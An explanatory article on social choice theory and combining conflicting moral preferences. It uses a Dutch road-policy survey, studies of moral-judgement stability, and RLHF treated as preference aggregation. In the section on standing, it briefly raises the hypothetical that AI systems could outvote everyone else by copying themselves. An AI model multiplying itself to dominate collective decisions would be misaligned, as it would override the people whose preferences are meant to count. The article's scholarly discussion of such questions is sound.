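# Combining conflicting moral preferences: social choice when groups disagree about trade-offs

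## What it means to combine conflicting moral preferences

Combining conflicting moral preferences means deriving one decision or ranking of options from the views of people who disagree about what matters most. Parliaments and committees do this routinely, and designers of automated systems now face the same task. Social choice theory is the study of methods for doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as a cluster of models and results about turning individual votes, preferences or judgments into collective ones.

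Road policy illustrates the difficulty. A government can lower speed limits, rebuild junctions, or cut the taxes that pay for roads, and each measure affects deaths and injuries, travel times, and household budgets. Everyone who uses the roads then lives with the same policy. In a Dutch transport survey, the majority put safety first, while one minority wanted shorter journeys and another wanted lower taxes. Each of these groups is a preference class, a group of people who weigh the effects of a decision in roughly the same way. No single policy gives all three classes what they most want, so whoever sets the policy also decides how much time or money a prevented injury is worth. A machine that applies the policy, such as a self-driving car, must also act on some such valuation, because any speed it travels at trades travel time against harm.

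### Facts, interests and values

Two people who back different speed limits may disagree about facts, such as whether a lower limit would prevent accidents. Such a dispute has a correct answer, and pooling opinions can help to find it. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if the members of a group judge independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is right more often than any one member. With three people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows. These conditions are hard to meet, and if each member is more often wrong than right, the majority of a large group is almost certainly wrong.

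They may instead agree on the facts and have different interests. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the speed of self-driving cars as an example. A faster car saves its occupants time, while a slower one saves energy and reduces pollution for nearly everyone else. A study Baum cites found that programming alone could change a car's energy efficiency per mile by 13%. An occupant and a bystander with identical moral views could still want different speeds, because each would benefit from a different one.

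Disagreement about values can remain after both of these are resolved. Two people may accept the same accident forecast, have nothing personal at stake, and still rank the policies differently because one gives more weight to lives and the other to time or money. Condorcet's theorem doesn't help here because there is no independent fact for the majority to get right. Baum raises a related objection to the argument that we should poll the public because crowds are wise. Judging that crowds produce better results requires a standard of "better", and taking that standard from the crowd would be circular.

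Observed choices rarely show which kind of disagreement lies behind them. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded the modern field, assumed that a person's preferences reflect both "tastes" in private consumption and socially directed "values", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. One driver may vote for a higher speed limit because she doubts the accident forecast, another because he has a long commute, and a third because she believes adults should be free to accept risk. The difference matters because better evidence might change the first driver's vote and a faster train might change the second's, but neither would change the third's.

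Even unanimous support for an option can be poor evidence that it is a good idea, because people may support it on the basis of mistaken beliefs. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Similarly, two villages might both back a bypass because each is convinced that the route will run past the other.

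### The basic vocabulary

In social choice theory, a *preference* is a ranking of the options, possibly with ties. The standard theory requires it to cover every pair of options and to be consistent. For example, a person who prefers safer junctions to a wider motorway, and the motorway to a tax cut, must prefer the junctions to the tax cut. A *profile* lists each person's ranking. In one profile, for example, Anna puts the junctions first, Bram the motorway, and Carla the tax cut.

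An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns any profile into one collective choice or ranking. Majority rule, the familiar example, picks whichever of two road plans more people prefer. Three people voting on two plans can produce eight combinations of votes. A rule can assign either plan or a tie to each combination, so there are 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, possible rules even in this small case. Most of them are absurd, and theorists reduce the number by imposing conditions that a rule must meet.

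The least controversial of these is the *Pareto condition*, or unanimity, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective must prefer it too. For example, if two junctions cost the same and every road user prefers the one with fewer crashes, the government should rank that one higher. The condition does not apply if even one person dissents, and Sen (1999) points out in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that it cannot address questions of distribution at all, because those always involve conflicts of interest.

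How much a rule can do depends on how much information the preferences carry. *Ordinal* preferences only rank the options. If Anna ranks junctions first, then the motorway, then the tax cut, the scores 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent her preference equally well, because only their order has meaning. *Cardinal* preferences also measure how much better one option is than another. If Anna's scores are instead cardinal and equal 3, 1, 0, the step from motorway to junctions is twice the step from tax cut to motorway. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, preserves the relative size of these steps, but any other change could distort it.

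We cannot tell from either kind of preference whether Anna's gain is larger than Bram's loss. That takes an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one person's or class's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss. An example is the judgement that cyclists gain more from a new junction than motorists lose by waiting at it. Cardinal scores do not supply this comparison, because multiplying all of Bram's scores by a thousand would change no fact about Bram but would let his scores swamp Anna's in any sum. Theorists also distinguish comparisons of gains and losses from comparisons of levels, such as the judgement that cyclists on the old road are worse off than motorists on the new one. Rules that add up utilities (numerical measures of how good an outcome is for a person) need comparisons of gains and losses, while rules that protect whoever is worst off need comparisons of levels.

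Economists have long disagreed about whether comparing utilities between people means anything. Lionel Robbins wrote in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", and Arrow also held that such comparisons have no meaning. Sen replies that comparisons can be rough, and that rough ones are often enough for a decision. Few people would hesitate to say that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. This reply is persuasive against Robbins's blanket scepticism, but it helps less with road policy, where the gains and losses in contested cases are usually much closer in size.

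### Admission, weight and what the loser is owed

The question "whose values count?" can mean who is consulted, how much weight their answers get, or whose preferences prevail, and each needs a separate answer. Suppose three cyclists each complain that a city's traffic system ignores them. The city never consulted the first. It consulted the second but gave cyclists' answers half the weight of motorists'. The third had an equal say and was outvoted.

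The cyclist whom the city never consulted lacks *standing*, which people have when their preferences are included in the aggregation. Baum borrows the term from law, where it refers to the right to take part in a case. A self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives standing only to them. It excludes everyone else, including the people who breathe its exhaust, even if the designer meant only to make the car convenient.

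A group must also decide how much weight to give each person who has standing. Democracies usually give each person one vote. Another option is to weight people by their stakes, meaning the difference in utility between the outcome they want and the one they do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that, in a choice between two options, weighting votes in proportion to stakes produces the greatest total utility. Under this rule, a family living beside a motorway would count for more than a tourist who drives along it once.

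Rules that give everyone equal weight can still rank options differently. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an option that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. A rule that adds utilities ranks the two options equally. A rule that multiplies them ranks the even option higher, because for every two people, one from each half, the product is 2 × 2 = 4 under the even option and 3 × 1 = 3 under the other. Both rules treat everyone alike but differ in how much it matters that some people do badly.

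The outvoted cyclist raises a different problem, because a class can have standing and equal weight and still lose, perhaps every time. The city may then owe its members reasons, compensation, a turn at deciding, or some protected minimum. A designer could make every choice on Baum's list, which covers standing, measurement (how to find out what people value) and aggregation, without considering what the city owes them. Sometimes the best answer is to avoid imposing a common decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that diners who cannot agree on a restaurant may do better to split up than to take a minority somewhere it really dislikes, but that a national government cannot easily do the same. The users of one road also need a common decision, since they cannot each have their own speed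 limit.

### Why some rule always applies

Baum's central objection to building a machine that simply does what society wants is that society has no single aggregate view. The result depends on how individual views are combined, so the designer still has to choose how to combine them. An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows how far the results can diverge. In it, 23 voters rank three road plans, A, B and C, as follows.

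| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three voting rules each pick a different winner from the same ballots. The Borda count gives a plan two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and passes its six ballots to those voters' next choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the plans two at a time. The majorities form a cycle, since A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method discards the narrowest of these victories, A's over B, so B wins.

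A group that declines to choose an aggregation rule still has one if it reaches decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an aggregation rule as a mapping from profiles to decisions, so any system that produces a decision for each profile has one, whether or not anybody wrote it down. An official who keeps the present road whatever people say applies a rule under which the status quo always wins. An engineer who programs in a personal opinion applies a dictatorship, in the technical sense that one person's preference always prevails. Tossing a coin is also a rule, and its output is a lottery.

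A machine could poll people about who should have standing and how to combine their views, but somebody must first decide whom it polls and how it counts the answers, so delegating these questions to the machine doesn't settle them. Baum compares this with the history of voting rights in the United States and elsewhere, where women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

The same reasoning applies to AI systems whose developers did not set out to hold a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs from a language model. A second model, called the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score outputs, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs that score highly. Even if people disagree, the reward model must give each output a single score. The usual approach treats the disagreement as random error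 around a shared standard. Halpern and colleagues argue that when people really disagree, fitting the reward model is aggregating their preferences, not just estimating a shared standard, and the trade-offs are hidden. Conitzer and colleagues likewise call the result a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

The argument rules out the defence that a system merely reflects people's values and is neutral between them. It does not show that designers ought to consult the public. They could instead build in an ethical theory from the start, such as maximising the welfare of all sentient beings, and Baum thinks the difficulties of social choice make that alternative more attractive than it first looks. But then only the people who picked the theory have standing in the choice of the machine's ethics, and they must still decide whose welfare the theory includes.

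### From voting theory to machine ethics

Ramon Llull proposed settling elections by pairwise majority votes in the thirteenth century, but the systematic study of voting methods began in France, with Jean-Charles de Borda in 1781 and Condorcet in 1785. Instead of working with votes, their English contemporary Jeremy Bentham added up utilities. Economists followed Bentham until the 1930s, when Robbins persuaded most of them to stop comparing one person's utility with another's. Earlier writers had examined the properties of particular procedures, but in 1951 Arrow started with the properties a good procedure should have and proved that no procedure for ranking three or more options has them all. From 1970 Sen showed that this impossibility depends on excluding interpersonal comparisons, and that acceptable rules exist once some comparisons are allowed.

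Researchers in machine ethics took up this subject late. In the early 2000s Colin Allen and colleagues described "bottom-up" machines that would learn morality from the people around them, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent machine should act on what humanity would want if it were wiser. Baum noticed that both ideas are forms of social choice and that their literatures had hardly discussed this. A workshop in Berkeley in December 2023 brought the two fields together and led to a paper by Conitzer and colleagues, which set a research agenda on who should give feedback to AI systems, in what form, and how developers should combine it. A year after that paper, Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, took as a premise that reconciling people's values is a normative problem of social choice as well as one of optimisation.

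By June 2026, when Halpern and colleagues published their survey, researchers had identified the voting rule that standard training resembles, proved that it fails in several ways, and designed alternatives. The survey also describes two ways a language model differs from an election. First, a ballot lists a few candidates, but a model can produce an unlimited number of responses. People compare only a tiny sample of these, so the system must extend their judgments to cases nobody has seen. Second, a fair ranking of responses is not enough, because users encounter the model's behaviour after it has been trained on that ranking.

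## How preference classes are found in choice data

Few people could say how many euros a year they would pay to prevent a hundred serious injuries, but most can say whether they would support a particular policy. Researchers therefore often infer people's weights from their choices. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) did this for Dutch road policy in *Computer Says I Don't Know*. They wanted to design a machine that takes account of moral disagreement in a society. Consulting a separate record of every citizen's preferences might take too long for split-second decisions, and averaging everybody into a single profile could hide minority views, so they used a small number of preference classes as a compromise.

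### The survey

Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, had collected the data to test whether people resist trading lives for money. In February 2017 they surveyed 99 members of a Dutch web panel who commuted by car at least three times a week. The survey described a large national road investment programme by its effects on four things.

| Effect | Change from the present situation |
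|---|---|
| Vehicle ownership tax, for each car owner | €300 a year less or more |
| Travel time, for each car commuter | 20 minutes per working day less or more |
| Serious traffic injuries, nationwide | 100 a year fewer or more |
| Traffic deaths, nationwide | 5 a year fewer or more |

Four effects with two possible values each give 16 policies. Each respondent supported or opposed all 16, shown in random order, knowing that opposing a policy meant keeping the present situation. This produced 1,584 choices. After a pilot with 30 people, the researchers had set the size of the changes so that the four effects would matter about equally to the average respondent. Some combinations were odd, such as fewer injuries but more deaths, and the researchers asked respondents to take them seriously anyway. Most apparently did, since the policy that improved all four effects got 98% support and the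 policy that worsened all four got 2%.

As with most observed choices, the answers do not show whether respondents were guided by moral values or personal interests. The survey described the tax and travel time changes as applying to everyone "including yourself", while the injuries and deaths were national totals. Martinho and colleagues assume the weights are moral because the trade-offs affect human well-being, but the survey had no question that could test this.

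### From choices to weights

The analysis starts from a utility function, which gives each policy a score. Martinho and colleagues used a linear one, in which each effect raises or lowers the score independently of the others:

V(policy) = β<sub>tax</sub> × tax + β<sub>time</sub> × time + β<sub>injuries</sub> × injuries + β<sub>deaths</sub> × deaths

Each effect has the value −1 if the policy reduces it and +1 if the policy increases it. The βs are the unknown weights, and a negative weight means people dislike an increase. Opposing the policy has its own constant utility, which covers any general attachment to the present situation and any effects that respondents imagined but the survey did not mention, such as pollution.

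People do not always choose the option with the higher score. They are sometimes inconsistent, and researchers never observe everything that influences a choice. The model therefore includes a random error in each option's utility. Under the usual assumption about how these errors vary (the type I extreme value distribution), the probability of support follows the *logit* formula:

P(support) = e<sup>V(policy)</sup> / (e<sup>V(policy)</sup> + e<sup>V(oppose)</sup>)

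The probability is 50% if the two utilities are equal, 73% if the policy's utility is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher.

Estimation finds the weights that make the observed answers most probable. With a single set of weights for all 99 respondents, the estimates are −0.98 for tax, −0.52 for time, −1.11 for injuries and −0.79 for deaths, with a constant of 0.93 for opposing. On average, respondents minded 100 more serious injuries slightly more than €300 more tax, though there may be no respondent who weighed the effects this way.

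A *latent class choice model* allows for several classes, each with its own weights and its own constant. The classes are latent, meaning hidden, because researchers do not sort people beforehand by age, income or opinion. They estimate the size of each class together with its weights. The probability that a randomly chosen person supports a policy is then an average over the classes:

P(support) = sum over all classes of (class share × probability that a member of that class supports the policy)

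One answer is weak evidence of which class a person belongs to, but 16 answers from the same person form a pattern that expectation-maximisation, a common estimation procedure, can use. The procedure starts with a guess at each class's weights and its share of respondents, then calculates the probability that each respondent belongs to each class, given all of that respondent's answers. Next, it re-estimates each class's weights, counting every respondent in proportion to their probability of belonging to that class, and updates the shares. It repeats these two steps until the fit stops improving.

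The procedure can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so careful researchers run it from many random starting points. *What factors influence HIV testing?*, a study of preferences among types of HIV test, re-estimated its best model from 150 such points.

### The three Dutch classes

Martinho and colleagues chose three classes, with these estimates. An asterisk marks a value not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

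| | Tax-focused | Safety-focused | Time-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 14% | 65% | 22% |
| Weight on tax | −2.56 | −0.967 | −1.02 |
| Weight on travel time | −0.119* | −0.328 | −1.72 |
| Weight on serious injuries | −0.209* | −1.92 | −0.745 |
| Weight on deaths | −0.561* | −1.41 | −0.36* |
| Constant for opposing | −0.519* | 1.52 | 1.24 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Martinho and colleagues call the classes "financially-driven", "want-it-all's" and "efficient". The majority class is called "want-it-all's" because it wants improvements in all four effects, but its largest weights are on injuries and deaths, so "safety-focused" describes it better.

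Dividing one weight by another shows how much of one outcome each class would trade for another. The safety-focused class values 100 fewer serious injuries a year about as much as a €600 cut in every owner's annual tax, while the time-focused class values them at about €220. The time-focused class values 20 minutes off the daily commute at about €500 a year, and the safety-focused class values it at about €100. The €600 and €500 figures depend heavily on the assumption that utility is linear, because the survey never offered a tax change of more than €300.

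The same estimates also give the probability that an individual belongs to each class. If a respondent supports a policy that is cheaper and faster but more dangerous, and opposes its exact opposite, she is almost certainly not safety-focused. The probability is 53% that she is time-focused and 44% that she is tax-focused. If she also supports a policy that is cheaper but slower and more dangerous, the probability that she is tax-focused rises to 94%.

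### Two contests between policies

Martinho and colleagues calculated each class's utility for all 16 policies. In every class, the policy that improves everything ranks first and the policy that worsens everything ranks last. The classes disagree about policies that improve some effects and worsen others, and their rankings differ most on policies 3 and 7.

- Policy 3 cuts tax and travel time but causes more injuries and more deaths.
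- Policy 7 is its mirror image. Taxes rise and journeys take longer, but there are fewer injuries and deaths.
- Policy 11 cuts tax, travel time and deaths but causes more injuries.

Contest A is between policies 3 and 7, and Contest B is between policies 11 and 7. The table gives the published utilities, with each class's constant in the last column.

| Class | Share | Policy 3 | Policy 7 | Policy 11 | Constant |
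|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-focused | 14% | 1.390 | −2.428 | 2.512 | −0.519 |
| Safety-focused | 65% | −0.515 | 3.555 | 2.305 | 1.520 |
| Time-focused | 22% | 2.875 | −0.395 | 3.595 | 1.240 |

In both contests the safety-focused majority prefers policy 7 and the two minorities prefer the other policy. The majority's preference is much stronger in Contest A, where its utilities are 4.07 apart, than in Contest B, where they are 1.25 apart. Deaths fall under both policies in Contest B, so they cancel out, and the majority is left weighing fewer injuries against lower taxes and shorter journeys. The minorities have strong preferences in both contests. The gaps for the tax-focused and time-focused classes are 3.8 and 3.3 in Contest A, and 4.9 and 4.0 in Contest B. Comparing gaps across classes requires the further assumption that their units are comparable.

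In their published figures, Martinho and colleagues added the constant to the utility of each policy, even though the constant is the utility of *opposing* a policy. For the safety-focused class, policy 11 has a utility of 0.785, and the table shows 0.785 + 1.52 = 2.305. This doesn't affect a class's comparisons between policies, since the same constant is added to all of them, but it can mislead in other uses. The safety-focused class gets less utility from policy 11 (0.785) than from keeping the present situation (1.52), and the logit formula gives its members only a 32% chance of supporting the policy, although a score of 2.305 looks like approval. The constants also differ between classes, so they affect any rule that depends on which class is worst off.

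The contests are also more hypothetical than the survey, because respondents compared each policy only with the present situation. A class's preference between policies 3 and 7 is therefore calculated from its weights. In the survey, a majority preferred the present situation to each of the three policies, with 29% supporting policy 3, 44% policy 7 and 46% policy 11.

The three-class model reproduces those figures fairly well. It predicts support of 27%, 44% and 51%, while the model with one set of weights predicts 21%, 37% and 56%. This is some reason to trust the classes as a description of how this sample answered, although the researchers fitted both models to the same answers.

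### One set of weights or three

Martinho and colleagues next tested whether accounting for the classes would change an AI system's decisions. They compared two hypothetical systems that choose policies for a society. One used the single set of weights. The other multiplied each class's utility for a policy by the class's share and added up the results, treating the shares as degrees of confidence in rival moral views. Both ranked the 16 survey policies identically. The researchers then generated 5,000 random pairs of policies whose effects could take any value between the survey's extremes, such as a tax cut of €150. The systems chose different policies in 85 pairs, or 1.7%.

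The 85 cases, which Martinho and colleagues take as a hint that moral uncertainty matters, are weak evidence for it because all of them are near-ties. The paper plots the differences in utility on axes that run only from −0.15 to 0.15, whereas the classes' preferences in Contest A differ by more than three units.

The two systems disagree so rarely because a share-weighted sum of linear utilities is itself a linear utility, with the average of the classes' weights. The second system therefore behaves as if it had a single set of weights, roughly −1.20 for tax, −0.60 for time, −1.43 for injuries and −1.07 for deaths. Relative to tax, these give slightly more weight to safety and slightly less to time than the single-class estimates do. This is consistent with the three disagreements that the paper describes in detail. In each, the one-class system picked the faster policy and the three-class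 system picked the safer one.

The experiment compares two ways of averaging and does not measure how much the classes disagree. In each of Contests A and B, the two systems choose the same policy even though the classes are divided. Knowing the classes matters more for rules that keep them separate, such as those that protect the worst-off class or give each class a turn.

### How many classes?

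More classes always fit the data at least as well, because each brings new weights to adjust. Researchers therefore use criteria that penalise complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = k × ln(N) − 2 × ln(L)

where k is the number of estimated values, N the number of choices and L the probability that the model gives to the observed choices. A lower BIC is better. Here each extra value costs ln(1,584), or about 7.4 points, and each extra class adds six values: four weights, a constant and a share.

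| Classes | Estimated values | Log-likelihood, ln(L) | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −721.2 | 1,479.3 |
| 2 | 11 | −659.6 | 1,400.3 |
| 3 | 17 | −622.1 | 1,369.5 |
| 4 | 23 | −595.8 | 1,361.0 |

The fourth class adds a penalty of 44 points but improves the fit by 53, so four classes score better on the BIC than three. Martinho and colleagues concluded that the best number was four or more, which they considered too many to interpret meaningfully. They instead used a simpler measure, the percentage improvement in log-likelihood over the one-class model, and stopped at three because the fourth class added less than 4 percentage points. They do not explain why they chose this threshold. In their closing discussion, they recommend criteria such as the BIC for deciding how much moral variety to build into a machine, but they did not follow that advice when they chose three classes. They also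 did not estimate a five-class model, so it is unknown which number of classes has the best BIC. Others could estimate one from the answers, which Chorus and colleagues have released as the *Taboo trade off aversion Dataset*.

Researchers commonly depart from the number of classes that fits best statistically. In *Diagnostic Testing Preferences in Rural and Vulnerable Populations During a Pandemic*, five classes had slightly better statistical fit, but the researchers also considered whether the classes reappeared consistently and were useful for the question at hand. The number can also change with the question. *Task Shifting, eHealth and Shared Decision‐Making*, a study of primary healthcare, found two classes in choices about an acute health problem and three in choices about a routine examination.

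The analyst's choice of how many classes to use is harmless when the classes only illustrate that people differ. It matters more when a rule gives each class a veto or a guaranteed minimum, because the choice then determines how many groups get that protection. A fourth class might have split the safety-focused majority, or revealed a small group that does worse than either minority.

### Real groups or a convenient summary?

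The estimates for the smaller classes are imprecise. With 99 respondents, the tax-focused class amounts to about 14 people, and only its weight on tax is statistically distinguishable from zero. These people care a great deal about tax, but the sample is too small to show what else they care about. The data therefore do not support Martinho and colleagues' claim that they "care only about lowering vehicle ownership taxes". The class's estimated weight on deaths is −0.561, larger than the time-focused class's −0.36, and it narrowly misses significance (p = 0.06). We also can't tell which minority is larger, because the difference between 14% and 22% is well within the margin of error. We can be more confident about which option the tax-focused class prefers in Contest A, because its weight on tax is nearly three times its other weights combined.

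The original analysis raises a harder problem for the idea of distinct groups. Chorus and colleagues also fitted models with no classes, in which each weight varies continuously from person to person, as height does. One of these has only 10 estimated values, fewer than the three-class or four-class model, yet it fits better than both, with a log-likelihood of −585.6. By the formula above, its BIC is about 1,245, against 1,370 for three classes. This suggests that most respondents lie along a range, and that the classes are regions of that range.

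The regions still have some basis in the data. When Chorus and colleagues allowed the weights to be correlated, people who put more weight on injuries also tended to put more on deaths. Some road users do seem to be safety-minded, even if no sharp line separates them from the rest. Some analysts combine classes with continuous variation. The HIV testing study, for example, compared models of this kind with up to ten classes.

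Chorus and colleagues also found a pattern that linear weights cannot capture. Some respondents seemed to object to the trade itself when a policy increased injuries or deaths but cut taxes or travel time. Such a trade lowered a policy's utility by 0.44 units on average, on top of the weights of the separate effects. This estimate is only borderline significant, and the size of the penalty varied widely between people. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) have since tested the same kind of model on health decisions in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*. Policies 3 and 11 involve such a trade and policy 7 does not, so the linear utilities may overstate how acceptable policies 3 and 11 are to people who object to it.

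The classes are therefore best read as a summary of how 99 car commuters answered 16 questions. The summary is useful because it shows which trade-offs divide people and roughly how many favour each side, but it is not evidence of three camps whose members recognise one another or would organise politically.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

All of this assumes that respondents have stable preferences. If many of them would answer differently a week later, a class might reflect little more than their mood when they took the survey.

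In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. In each dilemma, an agent could cause one person's death to save five others. Between 8% and 20% of participants, depending on the dilemma, moved from one side of the scale to the other. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, similar to that for other measures of moral judgement. They argue that such reversals cast doubt on both answers, since incompatible judgements about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct, though a change made for good reasons would be less worrying.

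Choices about who should get a scarce kidney are closer in form to the Dutch survey. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of fictional patients who differed in features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled. In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers for analysis. They almost never changed their answer on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, but they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial pairs.

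People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain those departures. Answers were least stable when a person's estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. If the same holds for road policy, the safety-focused class should have a more stable preference for policy 7 in Contest A, where the gap is 4.07, than in Contest B, where it is 1.25.

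Boerstler and colleagues also estimated a separate model of each person's choices from each session, and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person matched on about 80% of pairs, and models of two different people on about 74%. Some of the mismatch between models of the same person came from estimation error. Sixty answers are too few to estimate a model exactly, so even the models of a simulated person who followed one fixed rule matched on only 88% of pairs. The models used to compare different people contained less of this error because they drew on all of each person's sessions, so the real gap between self-agreement and agreement with others is probably wider than six points.

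*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, gave similar results. It analysed 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. They changed their answers to repeated kidney cases 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Their estimated weights also drifted, and models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Predictions were least accurate for people whose answers and weights were both unstable. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were stable in both.

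How to handle such changes depends on their cause. Many of the more consistent participants relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they believed, in which case a machine should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right. The same ambiguity could affect the Dutch classes, since a respondent who stopped reading after the line about tax would look as if they cared mainly about tax.

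In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their kidney decisions. Strong priorities may last longer than the finer weights. In *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain*, patients' estimated weights agreed only weakly with those from three months earlier (kappa 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet 88% of those who had given pain relief at least half the total weight still ranked it first or second. These were medical choices, and the patients' experience of treatment may have given them good reason to change.

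Developers who train AI systems on human judgements rarely check whether the same person would give the same answer again. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which 56 reported asking the same annotators again. Repeated ratings can differ considerably. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

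The Dutch classes can still be meaningful despite these findings. The logit formula already allows for some inconsistency, and random reversals by individuals partly cancel out in a large group. The kidney results even suggest that the formula overstates the role of chance. Under the formula, a member of the safety-focused class has a 63% probability of supporting policy 7. If each member decided that way, people asked repeatedly would give their usual answer little more than 63% of the time, but Boerstler and colleagues found that people did so about 86% of the time even on controversial cases. Much of the remaining 37% may therefore come from members who consistently oppose policy 7, with their disagreement with the rest of the class counted as random error in the model. Asking the 99 commuters a second time would have helped to separate consistent disagreement from chance, but they were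 surveyed only once.

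## Who is counted, and which of their preferences

Somebody has to decide whose preferences count before any rule can combine them. The Dutch survey recruited only car commuters, although cyclists, pedestrians and children also face risks on the same roads.

Deciding who is counted is the first of Baum's three choices, which are standing, measurement (by a vote, a questionnaire or a record of behaviour, for example) and aggregation. Designers who overlook these choices still make them by default. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it, so only those users had standing, their messages were the measure of their values, and those who wrote most often had the most influence. Tay soon produced obscenities that many other people did not want.

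### Why a vote cannot settle these choices

Suppose the Dutch government wants the public to vote on whether cyclists should have a say in road policy. It must first decide who can vote. Car commuters might vote to keep cyclists out, while the whole population might vote to let them in. Choosing between these electorates by a vote would require a third electorate, and the same question would arise about that one.

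Choosing how to measure preferences leads to the same regress as choosing how to combine them. A questionnaire about whether cars should learn from people's driving or from their stated opinions already relies on stated opinions. A vote between majority rule and the Borda count already requires a rule for counting the votes.

Accepting any electorate that votes to keep itself as it is would be one way to stop the regress, but several electorates could pass that test. Car commuters might vote to keep the decision to themselves, while the whole population might vote to keep it open to everyone.

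The choice therefore needs a justification that does not come from another vote. Kevin Baum (not the Seth Baum cited for the three choices) and Slavkovik reach a similar conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025). They argue that consulting the public moves the moral decisions elsewhere, often somewhere less visible. They consider even anonymity, the condition that a person's identity should not affect how much their view counts, a moral position, because background and experience sometimes give a person's view a claim to extra weight.

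The regress rules out a neutral starting point, but some starting points are easier to defend than others. The usual reason for consulting the public is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Anyone who gives that reason but consults only motorists has to explain why it doesn't also apply to cyclists.

### Who has standing on a Dutch road

A machine that used the three Dutch classes to set road policy would count only car commuters' preferences. A cyclist without a car gains nothing from a lower vehicle tax or a faster drive, so adding cyclists would probably enlarge the safety-focused majority. Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee (2017), in *Terechte kritiek op MKBA-methodiek*, suggest that cyclists may put more weight on safety than drivers do even when choosing their own routes, because a crash is more likely to kill a cyclist. This is a conjecture, since they had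 studied only drivers.

Children are harder to include. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and elections exclude children on the ground that they cannot yet make reasoned judgements. Baum thinks excluding them may matter little if parents have standing, since parents care about their children's interests. Future generations have no such advocates, and nobody can survey them. A proxy would have to answer for them, and a designer would have to choose the proxy. Baum also asks whether to count animals and AI systems, since AI systems could outvote everyone else by copying themselves.

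A wider consultation than the 2017 survey is feasible. *Resultaten van een nationale raadpleging* (Tuit, Mouter and colleagues, 2025) reports on a national consultation about road-safety measures for the Dutch infrastructure ministry.

### Correcting the sample by lottery

Developers who train AI systems on human feedback also have to decide whom to ask, and they often use whoever is available. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to correct the resulting bias with *sortition*, the selection of a representative panel by lottery, which organisers of citizens' assemblies also use. They used data on 1,394 raters from several countries from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language models' responses and gave details about themselves.

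Their target population was adults in the United States. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each group's share of the panel to differ from its share of the population by up to a tenth. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members. Many panels of that size met them, so an algorithm constructed a lottery over those panels. The algorithm maximized the chance of selection for the person least likely to be picked, then for the next least likely, and so on.

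Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the *hard panel*, they drew one panel and trained a model only on its members' preferences. For the *soft panel*, they kept all the raters but weighted each by π<sub>i</sub>, the probability that the lottery would select that person:

Soft-panel loss = (1/145) × sum over all raters of (π<sub>i</sub> × L<sub>i</sub>)

Here L<sub>i</sub> is the average training loss on rater i's comparisons, which is high when the model disagrees with that rater. A rater with an 80% chance of selection counts eight times as much as one with a 10% chance. The selection probabilities add up to 145, so the soft-panel loss equals the average hard-panel loss over the panels the lottery might draw.

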